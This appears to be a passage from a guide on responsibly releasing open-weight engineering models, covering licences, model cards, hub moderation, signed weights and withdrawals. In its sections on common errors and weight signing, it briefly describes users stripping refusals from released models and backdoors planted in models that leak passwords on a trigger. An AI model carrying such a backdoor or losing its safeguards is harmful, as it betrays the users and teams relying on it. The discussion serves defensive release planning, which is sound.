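The other possibility is to keep the sensitive documents out of training and put them in a database that the model can search. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this for hosted models, with the provider opening the database only to trusted users. It can also work with published weights, because the database stays on the team's server, where the team can log each query, correct a document, or close an account. Users could still copy the documents out one query at a time, so the team needs to limit how much each account can retrieve.

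Supplying documentation from a database instead of training on it gives a weaker model, since training on the documentation helped ChipLingo far more than supplying the right document did. A plant that keeps its control network off the internet also could not reach a supplier's server and would have to run the database itself.

### Three invented cases

The models and figures below are invented.

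| | Building-code assistant | Verilog model | Process-control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public regulations and guidance | Public circuits under open licences | One water company's manuals, alarm logs and control settings |
| Does anything forbid publication? | No | No | Yes, the company's security rules and its contracts with suppliers |
| Gain over the best downloadable model | 22 points on code questions | −1.3 points on circuit tasks | 59 points on questions about the plant |
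| Can the team leave the sensitive part out? | There is none | There is none | Only by losing most of the gain |
| Who loses under narrower access? | Small builders and homeowners | Students and researchers | Nobody outside the company needs it |

The building-code assistant gains 22 points, by far the larger gain of the two models trained on public data. The team asked a fire engineer and a building inspector how somebody might misuse the model, and the only harm they could name was a wrong answer that nobody checked. Since they identified no misuse that the gain would make easier, the team chooses open download. It also has the model look up current regulations in a local copy, because the weights will not reflect later changes to building codes. If one of the standards turned out to belong to a body that sells it, and the model could recite long passages, the team would have to get permission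 or retrain the model without that standard before releasing it.

The Verilog model's developers tested it and the best open rival on the same 300 tasks. The new model solved 20 tasks that the rival failed, and the rival solved 24 that the new model failed. The rival therefore led by 4 tasks, or 1.3 points, with a standard error of √((0.067 + 0.080 − 0.013²)/300), or about 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the new model's gain is −5.7 to +3.0 points. Because the whole interval is below the 5-point threshold, the team publishes the weights for anyone to download.

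An average score can hide an unusual skill, though. Suppose a chip-security specialist found that reviewers missed deliberate faults far more often in this model's circuits than in the rival's. The team would then reverse its choice and withhold the weights while it investigated.

The process-control model answers 71% of questions about the plant, and the best downloadable model answers 12%. Nobody else has the plant's records, so the argument that someone else will publish an equivalent does not apply. When the team filtered out the control settings, network layout and alarm logs, the model lost what made it useful, and its score fell to 20%, barely above the 18% of a version trained only on public manuals.

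The team gives the water company the weights to run on its own machines and publishes nothing trained on the records. It could separately release the version trained on public manuals, though few people would want it. The choice would change if the plant had closed for good and no other site used the same design, because the records would then no longer describe anything a person could attack, provided the company and its suppliers also agreed to publication.

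### Common errors

Users can remove refusals from an open-weight model, though some teams count them as a lasting safeguard. Transformer reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals appeared after its release. A team can check for this mistake by crossing out every sentence in its written decision that depends on the model refusing. If the remaining sentences don't justify the release, the team has chosen too open a form.

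Another mistake is to test only the unmodified model. The team should also test a version retrained to comply with every request. If the model is protected by filtering, the team should test it with the filtered-out documents supplied, both before and after this retraining, because retraining combined with the documents beat every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried. The team can't assume that the maker of its base model ran such tests. Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

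Developers may also cite safety when the real reason for withholding a model is to protect a trade secret. Özcan and colleagues accept that protecting a competitive advantage or people's privacy can be legitimate, but they want developers to be more precise about what they are sharing. The reason matters because a confidentiality agreement can protect a secret but does little to reduce the risk from a dangerous ability. A false safety claim may also lead other teams to conclude that similar models are too risky to publish.

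If a company would license the weights to any customer who paid and signed a confidentiality agreement, without asking how the customer planned to use them, it is protecting a trade secret and should say so.

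## Writing the licence and the documentation

A team that has decided to share its weights needs to write a licence and a model card. The licence sets the terms of use, and the model card describes where the model came from, how well it works and where it fails. These documents mostly help honest users. They can't stop someone who already has the weights from misusing them, so they can't make an unsafe model safe to publish.

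### What each kind of licence can forbid

Most open-weight models carry a licence written for software. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found a permissive licence, usually Apache 2.0 or MIT, on 61.4% of them. Both licences let anyone use, change, sell and pass on the model, provided they keep the licence text and copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights, and withdraws them from a user who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent, so a company with patents should read that clause before choosing the licence.

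A permissive licence cannot forbid a harmful use. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, rejects any that bar use in a particular field. Some developers publish a separate usage policy, as Alibaba does for Qwen. However, most Qwen models are released under Apache 2.0, and their model cards do not mention the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for use restrictions because it grants broad rights and lists every condition for redistributing the work.

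Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) add a list of forbidden uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed licences of this kind, and the BigScience research project introduced one with its language model BLOOM in 2022. By 2025, 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face had a RAIL licence, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025). The lists usually forbid breaking the law, harming people and deceiving them. DeepSeek's own licence agreement also restricts military use.

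An engineering publisher could write narrower clauses, such as a ban on making counterfeit parts, but counterfeiters would ignore the ban. A broad clause can exclude legitimate users. If a licence forbids all military use, a valve maker that supplies the navy may not be allowed to use the model even for a ship's drinking-water system.

Non-commercial licences, such as Creative Commons BY-NC, forbid commercial use but permit almost everything else, so somebody who builds a weapon without trying to make money has arguably complied. These licences protect the publisher's sales, but they exclude most working engineers, and the publisher loses the EU AI Act's exemption for open models.

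Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that open-weight licences increasingly have custom terms. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 resembles the MIT licence, but companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement for commercial use, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Products that only embed the model in particular features are exempt. A large design-software company could therefore build K3 into a drawing tool, but might need Moonshot's agreement to let customers fine-tune it.

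| Licence | What it can forbid | Who could enforce it | Court enforcement for model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | Passing on the model without its notices | Whoever holds the copyright, if anybody does | None known |
| RAIL and similar company licences | Any use on the list | The publisher, through copyright or a contract | None known |
| Non-commercial | Commercial use | The publisher, through copyright or a contract | None known |

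### Whether anyone can enforce the terms

Software licences work because code has a copyright owner. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence could infringe copyright. Weights are different because a training program calculates them, and copyright requires a human author. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) concludes that developers probably do not own their weights and that many use restrictions in open-weight licences are probably unenforceable.

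The publisher could instead argue that the user broke a contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and someone who copies the file from a colleague has not agreed to any terms. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) also reports the objection that a person who accepts a RAIL licence need not enforce it against later recipients of the model, and that the developer cannot sue those recipients either.

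Nobody had tested a use clause in court by May 2025, and there seems to have been no case since. Public criticism has been more common than lawsuits. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* describes two disputes from March 2026. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without crediting it, though nobody had sued Cursor at that point. The Japanese company Rakuten released a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the MIT licence file.

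Klyman still expects private companies to comply, because breaking the terms carries legal risk. This seems right, so a use clause is a reasonable way to tell engineering firms what the publisher considers unacceptable. It is weak protection against anyone else, so a team should not count it as a safeguard when deciding whether to publish. If a model is safe to publish without a use clause, a permissive licence is usually simpler.

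### Terms that come with the base model

A team that fine-tunes another developer's model can often choose terms for its own changes, but the original developer's terms still apply to the rest. If the base model uses Apache 2.0, the team must pass on the licence and notices and mark the files it changed. Google's terms for its Gemma models require anyone who distributes a modified version to give every recipient a copy of the agreement, including its list of forbidden uses. A team therefore cannot license a modified Gemma model as a whole under MIT.

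This affects many chip-design models, since 11 of the 34 Verilog models described earlier started from DeepSeek-Coder. Their makers need to check whether the version they used came with DeepSeek's use restrictions. A model merged from two others has to satisfy the terms of both, which may be impossible. For example, the GPL, a software licence, forbids adding restrictions, so it conflicts with RAIL.

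Licence terms often disappear when one model is made from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared models on Hugging Face with the models they were made from and found that the licence differed in 14.98% of 320,065 pairs, usually changing to looser terms. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used automated rules to look for licence conflicts and found such "license drift" in 8.05% of fine-tuning links. It also found that 56.67% of adapters listed no licence. An adapter's makers may assume that a small file needs no terms of its own, but without a licence its users cannot tell what they may do with it.

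Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed models into software projects. In 35.5% of cases, a permissive licence replaced more restrictive terms, and only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences kept that type of licence. These figures probably overstate the number of breaches, because a project's licence covers its own code, and a program that fetches a model from Hugging Face when it runs doesn't redistribute the weights. Still, people who find a model through such a project may never see the model's restrictions.

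Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, points out that when an intermediary such as a cloud service hosts an open model, the licence obligations survive in theory, but customers lose sight of the licence. An engineering firm that rents a fine-tuned model should ask which base model it was built on.

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD) and found that 95.8% lacked the licence text. They argue that people who reuse such a model may not be covered by the licence and may have no permission at all. The risk is smaller if Henderson and Lemley are right that nobody owns the weights, but the fix takes only a minute. The team should save the base model's licence on the day it downloads the model, then put that file and its own licence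 beside the new weights.

### Rights in the training data

A licence on the weights covers only what the publisher has the right to give. Copyright and contract terms can also limit what a team may use, separately from the export controls on training data covered earlier.

*OpenRTLSet*, from the University of Illinois, addresses licensing before any training by including only GitHub code whose licence allows free academic and commercial use. It contains 131,000 Verilog modules, about 102,000 of them originally written in Verilog and the rest translated from other languages.

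The team also used a language model to write a description of each module. OpenAI forbids customers to train competing models on ChatGPT's output, so the team chose the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 70B. The team argues that commercial use of PyraNet, a rival dataset, would conflict with OpenAI's terms.

Even this careful process left licensing questions unresolved. The 70-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 is a version of Meta's Llama, and Chae and colleagues note that such DeepSeek models remain subject to the original model's licence. Meta's licence requires anyone who uses Llama's output to train and distribute another model to start that model's name with "Llama". It is debatable whether this requirement applies to a Verilog model trained on the descriptions, but few people downloading the dataset would think to ask.

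The team also removed comments from the code, which is where programmers usually put copyright notices. A careful user can recover the notices by tracing the modules to their GitHub origins. A repository's licence is also only a claim by the uploader, who may have posted an employer's circuit without permission.

Training on material without permission is riskier, and courts disagree about it. In 2025 one US court accepted Meta's fair-use defence for training on books, in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Another rejected the same defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Jewitt and colleagues note that much depends on whether the new product competes with the original and whether training retains copies of it. An engineering model could replace the handbook it learned from and retain copies of its text, both of which could weaken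 a fair-use defence.

German courts have been stricter. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The decision can be appealed. MBHB's *AI News Roundup* reports that the same court ruled against the music company Suno in July 2026 for training on songs without a licence. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026), which discusses the Suno case, warns that companies check their training data and filter their outputs but rarely examine the model file. A team can check the model for memorised text by prompting it with the openings of training documents and measuring how much it completes word for word.

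### Engineering standards

Standards are the hardest case because engineers need them, but ASME and similar bodies depend partly on selling them. Copyright protects a standard's wording and drawings but not the technical facts in it. A model that paraphrases the rule for how thick a vessel wall must be therefore carries much less copyright risk than one that reproduces the standard's text.

Copyright is less clear when a government writes a private standard into law. In the United States, an appeals court ruled in *Veeck* (2002) that a model building code could be freely copied as the law of the towns that had adopted it. In 2023 another appeals court found that it was fair use for the non-profit Public.Resource.Org to post, free of charge, standards that the law refers to. The court did not remove the standards' copyright, and the non-commercial nature of the posting helped the defence.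 The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to certain harmonised standards, without deciding whether copyright covers them.

None of these cases concerned training a model. A university that gives away a building-code assistant based on enacted codes has a reasonable argument in the United States, while a company that sells a model trained on standards no law mentions has a much weaker one. The contract under which the team bought the standard may forbid the use even if copyright law allows it.

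The safest course is to get the standards body's permission. Failing that, the team can leave the text out of training and have the model look up clauses in a copy that the user has bought.

### What the model card should state

Nearly all of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined had a model card, and 75.2% of the cards mentioned safety. That share is an overestimate because the researchers searched for keywords. Their list for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers includes words beginning with "capabilit", which appear in many cards that have nothing to do with weapons. A reactor model's card would count simply for containing "nuclear". The researchers also criticise many warnings as too general to use, such as a statement that the model may generate harmful content.

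The proposed template has fields for which models the new one came from, which models wrote its training examples, how it has failed and what nobody has tested. It is a good starting point, but an engineering team needs to add fields for the edition of a standard, the units and the tested range. The entries below are invented for the milling model in the earlier example.

| What to state | Example |
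|---|---|
| Data sources | 40,000 programs from one workshop, used with its written consent; public tool handbooks |
| Edition of each standard | Tolerances follow ASME Y14.5-2018 |
| Units | Writes programs in millimetres; mixed units in 11 of 300 tasks stated in inches |
| Tested range | Aluminium parts up to 200 mm on three-axis machines; titanium not tested |
| Known failures | 17 of 300 programs ran in simulation but cut the part outside tolerance |
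| Misuse tests | Solved 44 of 100 proxy tasks, against 46 for the best downloadable model on 1 December 2026; the true gain could be −11 to +7 points |
| Engineer's review | A manufacturing engineer must check every program for a load-bearing part before anyone cuts metal |

The edition of a standard matters because an answer that was correct under an old edition can be wrong under the new one, and nothing in its wording will show this. Units should have their own line because a mistake in them can go unnoticed for a long time. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds. A milling program written in inches but run in millimetres makes the part 25.4 times too small, which is easy to notice, but a unit error in one small dimension could be missed.

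The documentation should state the tested range so that users know where the results stop applying. When reporting known failures, the team should count designs that run but are wrong separately from those that crash.

The misuse entry in the model card should list the harm considered, the comparison models and their dates, and whether the team also tested a version retrained to comply with every request. If the team did not test for misuse, the card should say so and give the reason.

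A request for expert review is more useful when it says what kind of expert should review the design and what they should check. Guo and colleagues, who created the EngDesign benchmark, write that qualified human experts must validate any AI-generated design for a safety-critical field before people use it. The law already requires a licensed engineer's signature on some designs, and the model card can state that this requirement still applies to designs made with the model.

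Developers who adapt the model may drop most of its documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of the derived cards included a phrase such as "automatically generated". A team that starts from somebody else's model should write its own card and link to the original.

### The safeguards question at conferences

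Many engineering models first appear in research papers, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without a completed checklist. In one item, authors state whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models. They answer yes, no or not applicable, and justify the answer in a sentence or two. The guidelines suggest safeguards such as usage rules, restricted access and safety filters, but do not require evidence that the risk is low. In the 2025 instructions, "NA" could mean either that the question did not apply or that the information was not available.

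Two papers, one on engineering design and one on materials synthesis, answered that the question did not apply. This is too few to show how common that answer is, but it does illustrate how authors reason.

Guo and colleagues explained that they were releasing a set of engineering design tasks for testing models, with no pretrained model or large scraped dataset. Their explanation is justified, because although their automatic scoring could help somebody train a better design model, the tasks are ordinary engineering work and a misuser would gain little from them.

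Noh, Na and colleagues (2026), in *MSP-LLM*, fine-tuned language models with 7 and 8 billion weights to plan how to make inorganic materials. Given a chemical formula, their system proposes starting materials and puts steps such as mixing, heating and sintering in order. They wrote that there was no significant risk of misuse because the models "are only fine-tuned to output material synthesis planning predictions".

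The conclusion is probably right, but the reason is poor. A model that planned only the synthesis of explosives would be just as narrow, and it would not be harmless. Better reasons are that the system chooses from seven standard operations and gives no temperatures, times or quantities, and that the paper describes a release of code and training scripts rather than finished weights. These reasons would have fitted in the same two sentences, and a reviewer could have checked them against the paper.

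## Publishing on a model hub and dealing with copies

Once a team has a licence and a model card, it can upload the weights in an afternoon. Most teams use Hugging Face, which says it hosts more than 2 million models. Its staff can restrict or remove a model later, but they cannot test what each one can do. The publisher therefore remains responsible for what the model contains and for dealing with faults found after other people have copies.

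### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy is dated April 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to it by October 2026. The policy bars sexual content involving minors, harassment, hate speech, terrorist content, breaches of privacy or intellectual property, and anything unlawful. It also bars content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Clear violations face immediate action, according to the text quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

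Most engineering models do not come close to breaking the hub's rules. The most likely exception is a process-control model trained on attack code to recognise intrusions, because it may also be able to write such code. Its model card should explain the defensive purpose, since a moderator will probably read the card first.

Hugging Face can remove a model even if its uploader keeps to the list. A clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* lets the company moderate other content "in response to evolving challenges" from machine learning, without setting any criteria or notice period. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) also let it remove anything at its sole discretion if it has a concern. A firm that depends on a model from the hub should keep its own copy. Uploaders agree to cover Hugging Face's costs if somebody sues over what they posted, which a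 team with a supplier's drawings in its training data should know before uploading.

The rules also covered weapons, though loosely, in August 2023. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, reproduce that month's list of restricted content, which includes content that "promotes high-risk activities", such as weapons development, gambling and plagiarism. They read "promotes" as covering both a model's purpose and how people use it, but it is still hard to say whether a milling model that could help make a weapon part "promotes" weapons development.

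It is unclear whether the weapons clause is still in force. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* quotes much of the current list, and the quoted text doesn't mention weapons development, but it skips some passages. A publisher whose model could be relevant to weapons development should read the live policy on the day of the upload.

Hugging Face covers export-controlled technology under its general terms of service, which require users to comply with US and other export laws and forbid unlawful content. A model that can reproduce controlled military drawings would therefore break the terms, but Hugging Face leaves it to the uploader to know whether the drawings are controlled.

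### Gating a download, step by step

A publisher who wants to know who has the weights can put a gate on the download. The process, as Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes it, goes like this:

1. The publisher turns on access requests in the model's settings. Models have no gate by default.
2. The publisher chooses automatic approval, which admits anyone who shares a username and e-mail address, or manual approval.
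3. The publisher adds any conditions to the request form, such as a promise to accept, a box for the user's employer, a country menu or a list of intended uses.
4. The user logs in, fills in the form and sends it.
5. Under manual approval, the request waits until the publisher accepts or rejects it. A rejected user cannot ask again from the same account.
6. An approved user downloads the files in a browser, or with a script that carries a personal access token.

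Approval always goes to an individual, even when a whole company wants the model. The publisher can withdraw approval at any time without notice, and can download a list of everyone who requested access, with their names, e-mail addresses and request times.

If a model attracts 200 requests a month and each takes five minutes to check, manual approval takes about 17 hours a month. Meta's review of requests for its Llama models can take a few days, according to its help page *Hugging Face*. A publisher can also collect requests on its own website, check them there and let a script approve the accounts on the hub, as Meta did when it first released Llama 2.

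Users choose their own country from a menu on the access form, so their answers are poor evidence for export purposes. Hugging Face can block users in the EU from a gated model, but it determines location by internet address, which anyone can disguise with a VPN. As the legal checks showed, a manual gate may also bring the weights under export rules that an open upload would avoid.

A gate still has two modest uses. Gorwa and Veale point out that a licence binds users more firmly if they have to click to accept it than if they are only given a link to it. The email addresses it collects also let the publisher warn users about problems found later. A team that wants only the addresses can instead leave the model open and invite users to join a mailing list.

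### Reporting a model

Any user can report a model by choosing a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and describing the problem. The report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. This works well for a broken file, but it is a bad way to report that a model reproduces confidential plant records, because every visitor learns what to look for. An e-mail to Hugging Face's legal team is safer, and copyright owners have a separate address for takedown notices.

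After reviewing a report, staff can ask the uploader for changes, lower the model's ranking, restrict comments and other interactions, disable access or close the account. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes the full list. The uploader can complain to the company about the decision and, in a copyright dispute, file a counter-notice, which gives the claimant 14 US business days to take legal action.

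According to Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company generally encourages users and uploaders to settle problems between themselves, "intervening only when necessary". So a publisher should not expect staff to step in quickly over a technical dispute, such as whether a copied model gives unsafe advice on pipe thickness.

### GitHub, ModelScope and other hosts

GitHub mainly hosts software code, but developers also use it for models and related scripts. GitHub (2021) promises to take the least restrictive action that solves a problem, such as removing one project instead of closing the whole account. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, which mostly concerns fake and abusive media, explains that reviewers look at a project's setup, marketing, documentation and links. If an engineering project had an innocent model card but linked to a forum for counterfeiters,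 GitHub could consider both the card and the link.

GitHub's *Terrorism and Violent Extremism* policy forbids code, scripts and instructions that facilitate terrorist activity. GitHub also makes users responsible for keeping their uploads within US export law, according to 21CTO's *Can GitHub Remain Safe Under US Export Controls*.

GitLab, a rival code host, explicitly prohibits designing or modifying weapons, but the rule applies to people using GitLab's own AI features. It does not appear to cover a weapons-related model stored on GitLab.

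ModelScope is Alibaba's model hub. China blocks Hugging Face, so a publisher who wants Chinese users may need to post on both hubs and then post every correction twice. ModelScope is also subject to Chinese law, so Alibaba would find it much harder than GitHub to refuse a request to remove content. In 2021 a Beijing industry association asked GitHub to remove programs that imitated Xi Jinping's voice, and Gorwa and Veale found many of them still reachable from Europe two years later.

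| Host | Mainly holds | Rule closest to engineering misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Models and datasets | No unlawful content or malicious code; in 2023, also nothing promoting weapons development |
| GitHub | Code | No code or instructions that facilitate terrorism |
| GitLab | Code | No use of GitLab's own AI features to design weapons |
| ModelScope | Models and datasets | Chinese law, including any final list of export controls |
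| Civitai | Image-generation models | None specific to engineering; its best-known bans concern images of real people |

### How moderation has worked in practice

Hugging Face wrote most of its rules after problems arose. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model fine-tuned on posts from a forum notorious for hate speech. The company had no policy that covered it. Its chief executive first suggested the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the feature for trying it on the site. Staff then blocked the model completely. Gorwa and Veale trace the more detailed rules of 2022 and 2023 partly to this episode.

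In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that apparently generated singing in Xi Jinping's voice. Staff cited the licence of the underlying voice software, which prohibited political use. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that models doing much the same with Joe Biden's voice were still up.

As far as anyone knows, no court has enforced a use restriction on model weights, but in the Xi case a hub acted on one. If somebody uploads a version of a milling model advertised for counterfeit parts, the original publisher can therefore cite a licence clause against counterfeiting. Enforcement by hubs can also hurt honest publishers, since a complaint about one clause in a base model's licence could take down everything built on it.

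The closest case to an engineering model comes from computer security, where GitHub in 2021 removed code that showed how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's Exchange e-mail software. Hacking groups were already exploiting those flaws. Security researchers objected because their field normally publishes such code once a fix is available, and it helps people test their own systems. GitHub first drafted a rule against tools that support ongoing attacks, then adopted a narrower one against using its servers to deliver malware. Under a rule like that, a model hub would keep hosting a process-control model that could help an attacker until somebody used the hub itself in an attack.

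None of the cases that Gorwa and Veale or 404 Media describe involves a specialised engineering model. If a hub has restricted one because of the information it can give about chips, reactors or machining, the decision has attracted little notice. This lack of cases reflects what people report more than how safe the models are, because most people can recognise an abusive image, but few visitors to a model's page could recognise a harmful answer about process control.

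### The models that came back

In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, announced under pressure from its payment processors that it would ban models that imitate real people. People had been using many of these models to make sexual images without consent. Civitai gave uploaders short notice before removing the models, and its users began saving everything they could. Researchers at the University of Zurich counted at least 50,000 deleted models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them, about a tenth of those deleted, on Hugging Face that July.

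The uploaders gave the copies generic names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name found nothing. People who knew about a separate website could still find the copies, because it matched a model's old name, address or digital fingerprint to its new location. One user had written a program to move the files in batches.

Hubs could use the same fingerprints to block exact copies, and GitHub says it may match files this way to find terrorist material. But the method fails if somebody changes a single number in the file, and it requires the first hub to share its list of deleted models. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, including whether it planned to moderate the copies.

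Hubs also host models that plainly break the hubs' own rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on Hugging Face that have explicit file names and were made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, which the company's content policy forbids.

### What a hub can and cannot enforce

Hubs act most reliably when an outside body can penalise them. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, warned Hugging Face that Australians were misusing models from its site to make child sexual abuse material. The company then changed its terms to require account holders, before uploading a model, to take steps to reduce the risk that it could generate such material or "pro-terror material". If Hugging Face learns of a breach and fails to act, it risks penalties of up to A$49.5 million. No comparable regulator monitors engineering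 models that could help a weapons programme.

Automatic testing could help with some kinds of abuse. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) gave nine popular image-editing models on Hugging Face one simple request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied. The group later built a prototype that automatically tested apps on the site and flagged those that could undress people in pictures. This works because one request is enough and a program can judge the result. Misuse tests for engineering models are harder to automate because specialists must write the tasks and often mark the answers.

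Hubs could not review every model this way. If a reviewer spent one hour on each of Hugging Face's 2 million models, the work would take about 1,100 people a full year, and an hour is hardly enough to run a proper benchmark. The 300-task test described earlier took an engineer 30 working days just to write.

A hub can make a model harder to find, remove it from its own pages, close an account and enforce a clear term when someone complains. It cannot tell whether a new engineering model is dangerous, confirm who is behind an account, or reach copies on other sites and private disks. Hubs have rarely caught even abuse that is easy to recognise, so a developer has little reason to rely on one to catch a mistaken release.

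### Letting users check that a copy is genuine

Honest users face a different problem: telling the publisher's model from an altered copy. Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance on open-weight models in October 2026, and Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports their advice to "establish provenance before behavior". This means confirming where a file came from before testing how it behaves, because testing cannot show whether it is the file the publisher released.

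The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented processor. The model worked as an ordinary coding assistant until the trigger appeared, then leaked the project's passwords and keys. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a different backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. In an 8-billion-weight engineering model, that would be 1.6 million weights, and changing them might not affect benchmark scores at all.

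A digital signature lets users detect even one changed number. The publisher's part takes a few minutes:

1. Run every file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Changing one weight gives a completely different code.
2. List the codes with the version number and date.
3. Sign the list with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher holds.
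4. Post the signed list beside the weights, and the matching public key on the publisher's own website.

The user recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files, compares them with the list, and uses the public key to check that the publisher signed it. An unsigned list gives much less protection, because an intruder who can replace the weights can replace the list too. Keeping the public key on another site matters for the same reason. Attackers got into some of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

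Many engineers run a compressed version of a model so that it fits on a workstation, and its file hashes will not match the original's. If the publisher doesn't offer a signed compressed version, users will download one from someone they don't know. Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk. Users don't need to record that risk if the publisher signs the compressed version.

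Some developers still distribute models in Pickle, a format that can run hidden code when a user opens the file. Hubs scan for such code, but researchers at the security company F5 caution against treating the scan as a guarantee. Publishers can avoid the problem by using safetensors, which stores only the model's weights and their labels.

A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the file was clean when it was signed. A team that builds on a base model with a hidden backdoor will sign the backdoor too, so it should check the base model's signature before training.

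### Publishing corrections

Engineering models go out of date on a predictable schedule. ASME, for example, issues a new edition of its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code every two years. At release, the publisher can note these dates and decide in advance whether to retrain the model or mark it as out of date.

Other corrections come from users who find a fault. A notice should tell them which versions have it, what work to recheck and what to do in the meantime. For the invented milling model, it might read:

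> Versions 1.0 to 1.2 sometimes misread hole depths on drawings in inches. The fault appeared in 11 of 300 test parts. Recheck any part made from an inch drawing since September 2026. Version 1.3 fixes the fault. Until you install it, convert drawings to millimetres before using the model.

The last sentence matters because retraining takes time. Microsoft and Nvidia make a similar point about security, and advise companies to surround a model with controls they can update faster than its weights. For an engineering model, one such control might be a short script that rejects any drawing in inches. A publisher can write the script in a day and post it with the notice.

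A notice about a fault belongs at the top of the model's page, where new users will see it. People who already have the model may never visit the page again. If the model is gated, the publisher can e-mail everyone on the access list, but some of those people will have passed the file on. Suppose 400 accounts downloaded it and each shared it with five colleagues. The e-mail would reach 400 of 2,400 users, or one in six, so the publisher should ask recipients to forward it. The publisher should also write to developers who have built other models on this one, because those models probably have the same fault.

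### Withdrawing a version

Removing a model from the hub does not end other people's right to use it, so the publisher can ask them to stop but usually cannot make them. Under Hugging Face's terms of service, uploading to a public repository gives every user an irrevocable licence to use and copy the content through the site, and Apache 2.0 is irrevocable too. If the publisher closes its account, Hugging Face tries to delete the publisher's own repositories within 90 days but leaves other users' copies in place.

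A repository keeps its full revision history, so uploading a corrected file does not remove the old one. This helps an engineer find out why a part designed last year was wrong. But if the old weights contain something that nobody should have, the publisher has to clear the history or delete the repository.

The order of steps depends on what went wrong. The publisher should announce an ordinary fault first and as widely as possible. But if the problem is a dangerous ability or leaked documents, an early announcement prompts people to save the file, as Civitai's did.

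| What has happened | What to do with the weights | Whom to tell, and when |
|---|---|---|
| A design code has changed | Keep the old version, labelled with its edition, and add a new one | All users, before the change takes effect |
| The model gets one kind of task wrong | Post a corrected version and keep the old one for people checking past work | All users at once |
| Somebody is circulating a tampered copy | Leave the genuine version up | The hub and all users, with the correct codes |
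| The model recites confidential or controlled documents | Remove every version first | The documents' owner and a lawyer, then users, without explaining how to extract the text |
| The model helps with a serious misuse more than the test suggested | Remove every version first | The hub and a relevant government body, then users, briefly |

A publisher who removes a model's weights should usually keep its page. Deleting the page also deletes the model card, which lists known failures and tested limits, while copies of the weights keep circulating without it. If the hub's tools require deleting the whole repository to clear its history, the team can put up a new page under the old name with the card and a short withdrawal notice. Otherwise, an engineer who searches for the model a year later may find only a stranger's copy, with no sign that the publisher withdrew the model.
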